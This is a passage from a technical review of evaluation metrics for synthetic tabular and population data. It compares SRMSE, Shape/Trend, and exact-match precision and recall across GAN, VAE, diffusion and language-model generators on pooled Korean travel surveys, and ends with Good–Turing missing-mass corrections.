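The construction works for any number *n* of attributes. Let the real population be uniform over the combinations with an even number of yeses, of which there are 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Now fix the values of any *k* attributes, with *k* smaller than *n*. Changing one of the remaining attributes turns an even total into an odd one, so exactly half of the 2<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> ways to fill in the rest give an even total. The probability of the fixed values is therefore

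$$\frac{2^{\,n-k-1}}{2^{\,n-1}} = \frac{1}{2^k}$$

This is what *k* independent coin tosses would give, and the same calculation holds for the odd combinations. So all tables of fewer than *n* attributes match, and only the full table differs. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, describes a fidelity score that averages the errors over tables of one to five attributes. That score would miss the difference here whenever there are six or more attributes.

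### Do real tables behave like this?

No population follows a parity rule, and many common data sets have little structure of this kind. Tran, Backurs and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4*, trained classifiers on several standard tables, including Adult, which contains census records. They varied the depth of the decision trees, since a shallow tree can combine only a few attributes. Accuracy typically changed by less than 1 percent, so they concluded that low-order relationships dominate these tables. However, they tested only the prediction of one column, and a table with this result can still have combinations of three or four other attributes that never occur.

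Tran and colleagues also tested generators on tabular data with more complex structure. AIM, which fits low-order tables directly, reproduced tables of one to three attributes slightly better than their own method, Tab-PE, but Tab-PE did better on tables of five or more. Despite its closer fit to the small tables, AIM had only about half of Tab-PE's precision on a data set of artificial characters, 19 percent against 37, measured in a learned embedding. AIM's recall was higher, at 98 percent against 90.

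Transport researchers have also used pairs to detect impossible people. In *Population Synthesis with Deep Generative Models*, Darsel, Côme and Oukhellou count a generated person as a structural zero if any two of the person's values never occur together in the test data, as with a child who has a driving licence. They check pairs because matching whole records requires an impractically large test set when there are many attributes. They hypothesise that this is sufficient, but the parity example shows that it need not be. Every pair of values in that example occurs in the real population, so the test would find no impossible people in the all-odd model's output. The count is still a lower limit on the share of structural zeros that exact matching would find, because if a pair is absent from the test data, so is every full combination that contains it.

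Even this lenient test ranked models differently from SRMSE. With 0.03 percent of the Paris region's population as training data, a diffusion model, which generates records by gradually removing noise, had a three-way SRMSE of 0.69. A Bayesian network, which builds the joint distribution from simpler conditional ones, scored slightly worse at 0.79. But 5.7 percent of the diffusion model's people had an impossible pair of values, compared with 0.7 percent of the network's. A Gibbs sampler that could only copy training records produced no impossible people but had by far the worst SRMSE, 28.9.

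Zhang (2026), in *Measuring the Dependency Gap*, drew each column independently from its real margin, which removes all relationships between columns but keeps every margin correct apart from sampling error. On four data sets, the resulting data still scored between 0.978 and 0.998 on a common detection metric, where 1 means that a classifier cannot distinguish the data from real data. The classifier is a logistic regression that adds up a weighted value for each column, so it can detect almost no difference when the margins match. A score for pairwise relationships fell only to between 0.69 and 0.79.

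Boosted decision trees, which can combine columns, separated the same data from real records almost perfectly. The data were also nearly useless for training a classifier to find the rarer class. On Adult, a classifier trained on them had an *F* score of 0.10 for that class, compared with 0.71 for one trained on real data.

Modern generators make much smaller errors, but Zhang found that some of the error remains in the relationships between columns. On Adult, the tree classifier scored 0.607, where 0.5 is chance, on the output of a recent model, TabbyFlow. When he shuffled every column in both the real and the generated data and retrained the classifier, its score fell to 0.557. The margins therefore accounted for roughly half of the excess over chance and the relationships for the other half. A version of the model with half the width did just as well on the margins but worse on the relationships,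 so someone who checked only the margins would have seen no reason to use the larger model.

### The right people in the wrong numbers

Support precision and recall have the opposite weakness, since they ignore how often each combination occurs. Suppose the real population is spread evenly over the four combinations of having or not having a licence and a car. The model generates all four, but 97 percent of its people have neither, and each of the other combinations gets 1 percent. Precision and recall are both 1, because every generated person is feasible and every kind of real person appears.

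Only 2 percent of the generated people own a car, compared with half of the real ones, so a traffic forecast based on this population would have almost no drivers. The marginal SRMSE is 0.96 for each attribute, and the pairwise SRMSE is 1.66. The precision-recall curve would also show the mismatch, because the two distributions overlap by only 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.28.

Re-weighting such a population to the published margins does not repair it. Iterative proportional fitting brings each margin to the published 50 percent, but the four shares become 45.4, 4.6, 4.6 and 45.4 percent, and the pairwise SRMSE is still 0.82. The method scales the rows and columns of the table, which does not change the product of the "both" and "neither" shares divided by the product of the other two. This ratio is 97 in the model and 1 in the real population.

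Re-weighting also reduces diversity. In a generated population of 10,000, each of the 100 people with both a licence and a car now counts as about 45 people. The effective sample size falls to about 470 under a standard formula, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. *SemaPop* (2026) reports the effective sample size after calibrating a synthetic population to outside margins, to show how much diversity the calibration removed. Re-weighting also does not correct the errors in the parity example, because the margins already match.

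Frequencies and feasibility can also change independently over time. In a forecasting study, Darsel and colleagues compared a 1 percent sample of the 2013 census for the Paris region with the census of each later year. By 2021 the sample's marginal SRMSE was about ten times its 2013 level and its three-way SRMSE was three times its 2013 level, but the share of people with an impossible pair of values stayed fairly stable. Although the population's proportions had changed, a person who was plausible in 2013 was generally still plausible in 2021.

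The check a planner needs depends on the use. Forecasting the total number of cars requires correct margins, and forecasting how many pensioners drive also requires a correct table of age against driving. Neither check shows whether the simulated individuals are possible, which precision measures, or whether whole groups of real people are missing, which recall measures. In Kim and Bansal's Korean data, a training penalty against infeasible people raised both precision and the pairwise error.

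### Why one cannot simply compare full tables

A comparison of the complete joint tables would, in principle, detect both wrong frequencies and wrong combinations. Garrido and colleagues call this the naive approach, because the table becomes too large. Kim and Bansal's data have 13 attributes with 70 categories in total, which produce the following numbers of tables and cells:

| Attributes per table | Tables | Cells in all these tables |
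|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 70 |
| 2 | 78 | 2,160 |
| 3 | 286 | 39,122 |
| 13 | 1 | 197,406,720 |

The combined survey's 1,066,319 records occupy 264,005 of the 197 million cells, or about one in 750. The rest are empty, and structural zeros look the same as sampling zeros.

Random variation also overwhelms the SRMSE in such a table. Suppose a model is perfect and one draws *n* records from it. The generated share of a cell then has a variance of π<sub>c</sub>(1 − π<sub>c</sub>)/*n*. Adding up the cells gives

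$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{SRMSE}^2\big] = \frac{N}{n}\Big(1 - \sum_c \pi_c^2\Big)$$

If no single cell has a large share, a perfect model therefore scores about √(*N*/*n*). The largest pairwise table in the Korean data, age against type of work, has 153 cells. With a million records, a perfect model would score about 0.01 on that table. The same model would score more than 13 on the full table, which would indicate a very poor fit if the table were small.

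The same problem appears much earlier when the test sample is small. *Masked Diffusion for Travel Diaries Synthesis* (2026) compared its test set of 820 households with real households from the training data. Even these real diaries had SRMSEs between 0.14 and 0.74, depending on the attributes compared. A model with an SRMSE of 0.5 may therefore be close to the best achievable result, and its score means little without a real sample's SRMSE on the same attributes.

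Researchers therefore compare tables of intermediate size. Garrido and colleagues suggest choosing a few attributes, such as origin municipality, destination municipality and labour market sector, but the choice is arbitrary. *DATGAN* argues for testing all variables and their combinations systematically. *Copula-based transferable models for synthetic population generation* (2023) computes the SRMSE for sets of one to five attributes and also reports precision and recall. For tables of five to seven attributes, Tran and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance because they consider it more reliable than total variation when most cells are nearly empty. Adding attributes reveals more complex errors but spreads the same records over more cells.

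### Column, pair and joint scores in current benchmarks

Outside transport research, many recent papers on synthetic tables use two scores from the software library SDMetrics, called Shape and Trend. *XGenBoost* (2026) gives the definitions. Shape compares one column at a time. For categories it is one minus the total variation distance between the real and generated margins, and for numbers it is one minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The score is the average over all columns. Trend does the same for pairs of columns:

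$$\text{Trend} = \frac{2}{d(d-1)} \sum_{i<j} t_{ij}$$

Here *d* is the number of columns. If both columns are numerical, *t<sub>ij</sub>* is one minus half the difference between their real and generated correlations. Otherwise, it is one minus the total variation distance between the real and generated pairwise tables. When one column is numerical and the other categorical, the library first divides the numbers into bins (*Creation begins with understanding*, 2026).

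A perfect score is 1 on both Shape and Trend. The model that generates only odd combinations from an even population scores 1 on each, even though its precision and recall are both zero. The model with 97 percent of its people in one cell scores 0.52 on Shape and 0.28 on Trend. The two scores therefore detect and miss the same kinds of errors as marginal and pairwise SRMSE.

*DiffLTM* (2026) adds a "conditional shape" score, which computes Shape within subpopulations, such as the age distribution of car owners. This can reveal errors in small groups that carry little weight in the ordinary pairwise table. The score still involves only two attributes at a time, so the parity example passes. *DiffLTM* mentions computing Trend within subpopulations as a possible extension. That would expose the three-attribute parity error but miss the same kind of error across four attributes.

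Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 therefore usually add measures that look at whole records. *How Well Does Your Tabular Generator Learn the Structure of Tabular Data?* (2025) warns that a generator can trivially do well on low-order measures by sampling each column independently. It pairs Shape and Trend with α-precision and β-recall, two variants of precision and recall. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) uses the same four scores and adds a classifier test and a score for how well the generated rows satisfy the real table's constraints. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) also separates validity, meaning whether each row obeys the table's rules, from how closely the distributions match. Explicit rules can catch contradictions among any number of attributes, but only those that someone has written a rule for.

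*One Table, Many Queries* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents OTBench, the broadest recent comparison. OTBench covers 56 data sets and keeps its groups of measures separate. One group, called fidelity, combines column errors with errors in tables of one, two and three attributes. Other groups cover classifier tests, α-precision, or how useful the generated data is for training a predictor.

Among the general-purpose models, a Gaussian copula, which represents the columns and the correlations between pairs of them, led on fidelity. That is unsurprising because the fidelity measure is based on small tables, but the copula also led on the classifier tests and on α-precision. TabPFN-3, a model pretrained on many tables, led on usefulness for prediction. In OTBench, Wang and colleagues average the rank on β-recall with the ranks on a usefulness score and a test for copied records, so a model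 that misses part of the population can offset a poor rank on β-recall with good ranks on the other two.

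## Counting exact matches in a million survey records

The simplest way to judge a generated record as a whole is to look it up in a list of real ones. The list must be long, because a short one would miss many combinations that occur in reality. Kim and Bansal made theirs by pooling South Korea's household travel surveys of 2010, 2016 and 2021, which together describe 1,066,319 people. Their preprint appeared in 2022, and the journal version, with the same main results, in February 2023. Later studies have tested newer kinds of model on the same records.

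### A survey that stands in for a population

Kim and Bansal treated the pooled surveys as the whole population, which they call a hypothetical population. They trained their models on only 5 percent of it, about 53,000 people. Each model then generated as many people as the hypothetical population contains.

To make exact matching possible, they turned every attribute into categories, such as 17 age groups and five household income bands. Two people match if they fall in the same category for all 13 attributes.

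The training sample contained 30,837 of the 264,005 different combinations in the hypothetical population, or 11.7 percent. These were mostly the common ones, so 56.4 percent of the people in that population had a combination that the sample included. A planner who can only copy survey respondents would leave out the combinations of the other 43.6 percent, about 465,000 people.

Garrido and colleagues earlier tried something similar with about 75,000 people, using 40 percent for training and 40 percent for testing. Kim and Bansal objected that two sets of equal size from one survey resemble each other too closely to represent a small survey and a large population.

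Their own test is still easier than a planner's real task because the 5 percent sample is random, while a real survey reaches some groups less often than others. The sample's margins already matched those of the hypothetical population, so the re-weighting method in their comparison gave every respondent the same weight, which amounts to copying the sample.

### Precision and recall as counts

Suppose the model generates *M* people and the hypothetical population has *N*. Write *X̂<sub>j</sub>* for a generated person, *X<sub>i</sub>* for a real one, and *X̂* and *X* for the two whole sets. Then

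$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat X_j \in X], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[X_i \in \hat X]$$

The indicator **1** equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. Precision is the share of generated people who exactly match someone in the hypothetical population. The rest count as structural zeros, although some are presumably real kinds of people missing from all three surveys.

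Recall counts people, not combinations. If 500 people share a combination, generating it once adds all 500 to the sum. Lim, Yun and colleagues give an example in *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, with 100 people in nine combinations. One model generates only four, which have 30, 20, 10 and 10 people. Another misses the combination with 30 people but generates the other eight. Both have a recall of 70 percent.

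These counts differ from the support definitions in one useful way. A combination *x* that the model gives probability *Q*(*x*) appears at least once in *M* independent draws with probability 1 − (1 − *Q*(*x*))<sup>*M*</sup>, so the expected recall is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{recall}] = \sum_x P(x)\,\big(1 - (1 - Q(x))^M\big)$$

where *P*(*x*) is the combination's share of the hypothetical population. The model that gives the countryside a probability of one in a billion would almost always have a recall of no more than one half by this count, although its support recall is 1.

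However, recall depends on how many people the model generates. Even a perfect model that generates as many people as the hypothetical population contains would fall short of 100 percent recall. It has a 63 percent chance of generating a combination that one person has, and a 95 percent chance of generating one that three people share. In Kim and Bansal's data, the GAN had higher recall than the VAE when the models generated twice as many people as the sample contained, but the VAE had higher recall at 20 times the sample size.

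Kim and Bansal use the F1 score to rank models on both measures together. This is the *F* score with *b* = 1, or 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

They also used F1 to choose each model's settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. Computing F1 requires the hypothetical population, which stands in for data a planner does not have. A planner with only a survey might therefore choose worse settings than those behind the published scores.

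### The results

The table gives the main results, with the two added training penalties computed on one-hot vectors. The GAN is the Wasserstein version throughout.

| Method | Marginal SRMSE | Pairwise SRMSE | Distinct combinations | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-weighting | 0.008 | 0.020 | 30,837 | 56.4% | 100.0% | 72.1% |
| Bayesian network | 0.009 | 0.084 | 303,723 | 78.4% | 73.7% | 76.0% |
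| VAE | 0.055 | 0.127 | 355,277 | 81.0% | 71.8% | 76.1% |
| VAE, boundary distance | 0.095 | 0.218 | 265,875 | 79.9% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| VAE, average distance | 0.057 | 0.132 | 312,506 | 82.1% | 76.1% | 79.0% |
| GAN | 0.022 | 0.064 | 279,336 | 80.2% | 79.7% | 79.9% |
| GAN, boundary distance | 0.036 | 0.094 | 155,586 | 74.7% | 89.0% | 81.2% |
| GAN, average distance | 0.016 | 0.048 | 273,622 | 81.2% | 80.4% | 80.8% |
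| GAN, both penalties | 0.043 | 0.106 | 152,031 | 74.1% | 89.2% | 81.0% |

Copying the sample gives the lowest pairwise error but by far the lowest recall. Someone who looked only at SRMSE would see no reason to use a generative model.

The plain VAE raises recall to 81.0 percent, but more than a quarter of the people it generates, about 300,000, match nobody in the hypothetical population. It generates over 91,000 more distinct combinations than that population contains. The plain GAN has almost the same recall, but it generates about 84,000 fewer infeasible people and has half the pairwise error. The usual contrast between the two models therefore appears mainly in precision.

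The Bayesian network reproduces single attributes almost as well as copying does, yet 26.3 percent of its people are infeasible.

Kim and Bansal write in their abstract that the VAE with the boundary penalty generated "23.5% of the population ignored by the sample". This figure is the model's recall of 79.9 percent minus the sample's 56.4 percent, so it is a share of the whole population. The model covered at least 54 percent of the people whose combinations are missing from the sample. That share would be higher if the model also failed to generate some combinations that the sample contains.

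### Two training penalties

A model has no access to the hypothetical population during training, so it needs another way to detect new combinations that are infeasible. Kim and Bansal hypothesize that sampling zeros lie closer to the survey respondents than structural zeros do. The respondents are part of the population, so a real person the survey missed should usually resemble one of them.

They checked this by generating people with the plain VAE and GAN and measuring the distance from each new combination to its nearest respondent. Structural zeros tended to be farther away than feasible combinations, and the difference was clearer for the GAN. The two groups still overlap, as Kim and Bansal acknowledge. A ten-year-old with a driving licence may differ from a real child in only one attribute, while an unusual real person may differ from every respondent in several.

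The boundary distance penalty is based on this hypothesis. For a batch of *m* generated people and a training sample of *n* respondents *X<sub>i</sub><sup>S</sup>*, it is the average distance *d* from a generated person to the nearest respondent:

$$R_{BD} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_{i}\, d(\hat X_j, X_i^S)$$

Training minimises this quantity together with the model's usual loss, which pulls generated people towards the sample. The average distance penalty has a minus sign and includes every respondent:

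$$R_{AD} = -\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(\hat X_j, X_i^S)$$

It favors combinations that are unlike most of the sample. If a combination belongs to a single, unusual respondent, its distance to the nearest respondent is zero, so the boundary penalty does not discourage it. Its average distance to all respondents is large, so the other penalty encourages the model to generate it. Kim and Bansal intended this to recover both sampling zeros and combinations in the sample that the model had dropped.

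In the GAN, the boundary penalty raised precision from 79.7 to 89.0 percent and cut recall from 80.2 to 74.7 percent. The output contained about 99,000 fewer infeasible people, but the number of real people whose combinations were missing from it rose by about 59,000. The number of distinct combinations fell by 44 percent. Raising the penalty's weight kept increasing precision and lowering recall, so the weight controls the trade-off between them.

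Pairwise SRMSE rose from 0.064 to 0.094. Kim and Bansal conclude that SRMSE cannot reflect structural zeros and that researchers should not rely on it entirely. They are right, but the increase also reflects a real loss of accuracy in the proportions of the people the penalised GAN generates, even though more of them could exist.

Computing the same penalty on embeddings had a milder effect, with a precision of 84.6 percent, a recall of 77.7 percent and a pairwise SRMSE of 0.076.

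The average distance penalty brought smaller gains with little or no downside. In the GAN, recall, precision and both SRMSE values all improved slightly. In the VAE, precision rose by 4.3 points and recall by 1.1, although the model generated about 43,000 fewer combinations. Kim and Bansal infer that the penalty recovers fairly common combinations more than rare ones. The penalty's weight has to be moderate, because both precision and recall fell at the highest setting they discuss. Using the two penalties together never gave the best F1.

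### What F1 hides

By F1, the GAN with the boundary penalty is the best model in the table, at 81.2 percent against 79.9 for the plain GAN. The ranking depends on the choice of equal weights. The *F* score with *b* = 2 favours recall, and with *b* = ½ it favours precision:

| Method | *F*<sub>2</sub> | *F*<sub>1</sub> | *F*<sub>½</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-weighting | 61.8% | 72.1% | 86.6% |
| GAN | 80.1% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
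| GAN, boundary distance | 77.2% | 81.2% | 85.7% |

A planner who cares more about recall should prefer the plain GAN. If precision matters more, copying the survey beats both models, although the generative model was meant to avoid the limitations of copying. Kim and Bansal advise choosing a model according to the planner's goal.

F1 also has a less direct meaning here than for a spam filter, because precision and recall have different numerators. If a model generates a thousand more copies of a common, feasible person in place of infeasible people, precision rises, but recall does not change after the first copy.

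High precision can therefore be easy to achieve. Suppose a planner takes half the synthetic population from the plain GAN and fills the other half with copies of survey respondents. All the copies are feasible, so precision is the average of 79.7 and 100 percent, or about 89.9 percent. The gaps in the pairwise tables are also averaged, so the pairwise SRMSE would be at most about 0.042. Both figures are better than those of the GAN with the boundary penalty.

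Recall would probably be somewhat below the plain GAN's 80.2 percent because the GAN would have half as many chances to generate rare combinations, although the copies would supply any survey combinations it missed. No study on these data reports such a mixture, though it would be a useful baseline for any claim of higher precision.

### A language model trained on the same people

If a model is trained only on survey records, its only evidence that a six-year-old cannot own a car is that no respondent is a six-year-old with a car. Lim and colleagues expected a language model to do better because it has already learned from large amounts of text how age, work and cars relate. They fine-tuned a small one, a compressed GPT-2 with 82 million parameters, on 5 percent of the Korean records.

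They wrote each record as a series of statements in the form "The respondent's age group is …". A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the order of the attributes matters. If age comes before driving licence, the model can use the person's age to predict whether they have a licence.

To find a sensible order for the attributes, the researchers fitted a Bayesian network to the sample, allowing each attribute to depend directly on at most one other. Education status came first and was linked to age group and type of work, and age group was linked to driving licence and household size. They ordered the attributes in each training sentence to follow these links and compared the resulting model with one trained on randomly ordered attributes. When a model produced a value outside the permitted categories,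 they discarded the record and drew another.

They also retrained a VAE and a GAN, and tested GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, without further training. Each request to GPT-4o included 150 randomly chosen respondents as examples, along with instructions to check step by step that the generated person's age, household, work and travel were consistent.

| Model | Marginal SRMSE | Pairwise SRMSE | Distinct combinations | Recall | Precision | F1 |
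|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.037 | 0.089 | 331,747 | 81.5% | 73.6% | 77.3% |
| GAN | 0.032 | 0.094 | 263,925 | 80.8% | 81.4% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 0.220 | 0.617 | 40,666 | 50.2% | 84.6% | 63.0% |
| Language model, random order | 0.165 | 0.394 | 180,504 | 80.3% | 90.8% | 85.2% |
| Language model, network order | 0.249 | 0.604 | 120,541 | 76.0% | 95.3% | 84.6% |

Lim and colleagues propose the model with the network's order, and fewer than 5 percent of the people it generates are infeasible. But the random order has a higher F1 and a lower SRMSE. The main effect of using the network's order instead is to raise precision by 4.5 points and lower recall by 4.3 points.

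GPT-4o did worse than copying the sample, which gives a recall of 56.4 percent and no infeasible people. Lim and colleagues explain that it kept generating the most typical combinations. Their result comes from one prompt and one model that is now old, so it is weak evidence of what current models could do. It does show that general knowledge about people was not enough to make this model's output diverse. Generating a million people with GPT-4o would also cost about $1,075 in fees, whereas the small model runs on a personal computer in a few hours.

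*SemaPop* cites Lim and colleagues' work as showing that language models help distinguish plausible, rare and infeasible combinations, but the experiment supports this only indirectly. Lim and colleagues did not test the same network without its earlier training on text, so the gain could also come from generating attributes one at a time. Larger versions, with 355 and 774 million parameters, were no better overall, with F1 scores of 84.0 and 84.3 percent. Lim and colleagues take this to mean that even a small model can learn the necessary relationships, but the result is equally consistent with knowledge from text contributing little.

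### Settings that trade precision for recall

Two settings controlled the trade-off between the language model's precision and recall. One was the number of passes through the training data. More passes kept the model's output closer to the survey, which raised precision and lowered recall.

The other setting, called temperature, applies after training. If the model gives the next token *x* probability *Q*(*x*), then at temperature *t* it draws from

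$$Q_t(x) = \frac{Q(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_{y} Q(y)^{1/t}}$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose the model gives "no licence" a probability of 0.9 and "licence" 0.1. At temperature ½ these become about 0.99 and 0.01, and at temperature 2 they become 0.75 and 0.25. Low temperatures therefore favour typical people. In Lim and colleagues' tests they raised precision and lowered recall, and high temperatures did the opposite.

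Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), however, showed in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* that raising the temperature often fails to increase recall and can reduce it. They attribute this to the model giving every token some probability, when only a few tokens make sense at most points in a text. A higher temperature shifts probability to acceptable tokens that the model had underrated, but also to the far more numerous unacceptable ones.

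Such errors accumulate over a record. With a 1 percent chance of an impossible value at each of 13 attributes, about 12 percent of generated people would be infeasible. At the extreme, a generator that picked every category at random would have a precision of 0.13 percent, because only about one in 750 conceivable combinations occurs in the Korean data. Its recall would be about 0.5 percent, because a million draws spread over 197 million combinations would hit few of the real ones.

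Verine and colleagues observed the decline when a model wrote multiplication problems with their answers, a task where the correct distribution was known. As the temperature rose, recall first increased and then fell to zero. For programming problems, they used the share of correct programs as precision. They measured recall by how much more often a hundred attempts produced at least one correct program than a single attempt did. On these problems, recall improved little or not at all before it declined.

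They therefore recommend training for recall and lowering the temperature afterwards if precision is too low. Standard training minimises the average of −log *Q* over the tokens in the data. One of their alternatives multiplies each term by a weight:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{l} \bar Q(x_l)^{1-a}\, \log Q(x_l)\Big]$$

Here *x<sub>l</sub>* is the *l*-th token, and the bar means that training treats the weight as a constant. Setting *a* = 1 gives standard training. A value of ½ emphasises tokens the model already predicts well, and a value above 1 emphasises tokens it predicts badly.

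They tested these losses on story writing with a model of about a billion parameters. Because two stories never match exactly, they estimated precision and recall from samples. Standard training gave a precision of 81.4 percent and a recall of 8.9 percent. Setting *a* = ½ gave 99.3 percent precision and 0.2 percent recall, while *a* = 1.4 gave 54.2 percent precision and 11.9 percent recall. Another loss, which targets a chosen point on the precision-recall curve, raised recall to 12.6 percent with precision almost unchanged at 81.3 percent. The new losses can make training less stable.

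### Better models, or another point on the trade-off?

Verine and colleagues vary each model's temperature and compare the resulting precision and recall values. A model with higher recall at every level of precision is better, and the choice of temperature cannot explain the difference. The studies of the Korean data report only one pair of values for most models, so the comparison has to be less direct.

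The language model's gain in precision is too large to come only from giving up recall. Kim and Bansal's boundary penalty raised precision by 9.3 points but lowered recall by 5.5. The language model with random order has 9.4 points more precision than Lim and colleagues' own GAN and only half a point less recall. The language model with the network's order also beats the penalised GAN on both measures.

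However, the language models reproduce frequencies less accurately than the GAN, which F1 does not measure. The random-order model's pairwise SRMSE is about four times the GAN's, and the network-order model's is more than six times the GAN's. Lim and colleagues' printed formula differs from Kim and Bansal's, but both studies give the same SRMSE values for copying the sample, so the scales are probably the same. The random-order model reaches about the same recall as the GAN with a third fewer combinations. It probably produces too many people with common combinations that are likely to be feasible, which would both raise precision and distort the frequencies.

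Lim and colleagues reply that they put combinations that make sense ahead of an exact match with small tables. They also describe their task as the first stage of population synthesis, and a planner could re-weight the result afterwards. But re-weighting would not correct the relationships between attributes, and it would reduce diversity. It is unclear whether a population with 5 percent infeasible people and badly wrong proportions is better for a traffic forecast than one with 19 percent infeasible people and roughly correct proportions, and none of these studies ran a forecast to compare them.

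Tang, Lu and Feng (2025), in *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models*, report a smaller gain without this drawback. Their diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to training records and generates a synthetic person from pure noise in 1,000 steps. Tang and colleagues first convert the categories to learned embeddings, and at the end of generation choose the highest-scoring category for each attribute.

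Their model reached a recall of 83.8 percent, a precision of 81.1 percent and an F1 of 82.4 percent. It generated 288,862 distinct combinations, with a marginal SRMSE of 0.014 and a pairwise SRMSE of 0.034. It beats Kim and Bansal's plain GAN, the GAN with the average distance penalty and every version of the VAE on precision, recall and both SRMSE values. The GANs with the boundary penalty and the language models still have higher precision.

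The size of the improvement is less certain. Tang and colleagues copied the rival models' scores from Kim and Bansal because they found the method hard to replicate, and they drew their own 5 percent sample. When Lim and colleagues retrained the plain GAN and VAE, precision was 1.7 and 1.8 points higher than in Kim and Bansal's table. The diffusion model's lead in F1 over the best of Kim and Bansal's GANs is only 1.2 points, and the retrained GAN has slightly higher precision than the diffusion model. But Tang and colleagues used default settings, whereas Kim and Bansal tuned theirs extensively, so tuning might increase the lead. The diffusion model's recall of 83.8 percent is also higher than that of any GAN or VAE in the other two studies.

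Results from France make it doubtful that diffusion models are better in general. Darsel and colleagues trained models on 1 percent of the Paris region's population. Their Bayesian network had a three-way SRMSE of 0.43, compared with 0.47 for their preferred diffusion model. Of the people the network generated, 0.4 percent had an impossible pair of values, compared with 3.5 percent for the diffusion model. Training and sampling took 9 seconds for the network and 78 minutes for the diffusion model. In the Korean data, by contrast, the Bayesian network had lower precision and recall than the plain GAN.

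How researchers prepare the data can matter as much as the type of model. The French diffusion model treated age as a number and the other attributes as categories. When Darsel and colleagues made age a category too, the share of people with an impossible pair of values rose from 3.5 to 26.1 percent. All the Korean studies use age groups, and none tested age as a number.

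## How limited samples distort the counts

The Korean studies could count exact matches because their reference data described more than a million people. A planner usually has a much smaller survey, and exact matching against it penalises a model for correctly generating people whom the survey missed.

Measuring precision against a small sample can greatly understate it. In Kim and Bansal's hypothetical population, 56.4 percent of people have a combination of attributes that appears in the 5 percent sample. A perfect generator, which draws people from that population at their true rates, would therefore have a precision of only 56.4 percent when measured against the sample. The other 43.6 percent of its output would be counted as structural zeros, even though those people exist in the population.

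### Estimating the missing mass

The missing mass is the probability that the next real record shows a combination not yet in the sample. If *P*(*x*) is the real share of combination *x*, it is

$$M = \sum_{x \,\notin\, \text{sample}} P(x)$$

A perfect generator has an expected precision of 1 − *M* against that sample. Nobody can compute *M* directly, since *P* is unknown. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on estimating it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Their estimate needs only the number of singletons *f*<sub>1</sub>, the combinations that occur exactly once among the *n* records:

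$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If a reference sample of 1,000 records has 120 singletons, the estimated missing mass is 12 percent, and a perfect generator should score about 88 percent.

This works because each real record can be tested against a sample that does not include it. When one record is removed, the remaining 999 lack its combination only if the record was a singleton. If each record is removed in turn, the combination is missing in 120 of the 1,000 trials, and this rate estimates the missing mass of a sample of 999.

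The difference between 999 and 1,000 hardly matters. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the bias falls as 1/*n*. The random error is larger. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites proofs that, for any distribution, this error is with high probability on the order of 1/√*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the simulations in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), which used 100 possible outcomes, the estimate stayed close to the true missing mass both when the outcomes were equally likely and when their probabilities fell off steeply.

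The estimate assumes independent records, but travel surveys often interview whole households. Two young siblings may share every recorded value, so neither is a singleton even if no other household has such a child. The estimate is then too low. Leaving out one household at a time, instead of one person, should correct most of this.

Even the pooled Korean surveys are a sample of South Korea. They contain 264,005 distinct combinations among 1,066,319 people, and the singletons cannot outnumber the combinations, so the estimated missing mass is at most 24.8 percent. A perfect model of the country would therefore score between about 75 and 100 percent against these records. Counting the singletons would narrow that range. Without that count, it is unclear how many of the plain GAN's "structural zeros", which make up about 20 percent of its output, are real kinds of people.

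### Scores above the ceiling

A model can exceed the 88 percent that a perfect model would score in the example, for instance by copying its training records. If the reference data include the training sample, as the Korean hypothetical population does, every copied record is a match. If the two sets are separate, copying does not help, because the training records are just another real sample and should also score about 88 percent.

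A generator can raise its measured precision against either kind of reference by avoiding rare combinations, because the combinations missing from a reference are mostly rare. A generator that produces only the twenty most common kinds of people would have a precision close to 100 percent against almost any survey. A precision of 95 percent is therefore suspicious when only 88 percent of real people match the reference.

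The best safeguard is to set aside real records that are in neither the training sample nor the reference and score them with the same code, as if a model had generated them. With 1,000 such records and a true ceiling of 88 percent, the result has a standard error of about one percentage point. Good–Turing estimation gives nearly the same baseline for precision without held-out records, but held-out records also work for recall and for scores with no convenient formula.

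The perfect generator in the Korean example scores 56.4 percent, slightly more than a fresh sample would, because it sometimes draws people who are already in the sample. A fresh sample excludes those people, so it would score 54.1 percent, the share of the remaining 95 percent of people who have the same combination as someone in the sample.

Garrido and colleagues used a baseline of this kind for frequencies. On a table of four attributes with more than four million cells, they compared both the generated people and the real training records with the test data. The training records had a lower SRMSE than the GAN's output, but the GAN's frequencies correlated better with the test data. The GAN could correlate better without being more realistic, because a real sample also has random noise and a larger generated set can have less. A fair baseline therefore has the same number of records as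 the generated set.

### Recall depends on how much one generates

Recall, as the Korean counts showed, rises with the number of records generated, while expected precision stays the same.

Many networks for categorical data end in a softmax, a layer that turns scores into probabilities, none of them exactly zero. If the software then draws each category at random from those probabilities, every combination can appear, and recall approaches 1 as the output grows, even if the network is untrained. A generator that picked all 13 Korean attributes uniformly at random would reach 80 percent recall, about the level of the GAN and the VAE, after generating roughly 318 million people. That is about 300 times the size of the hypothetical population, and nearly all of the output would be infeasible.

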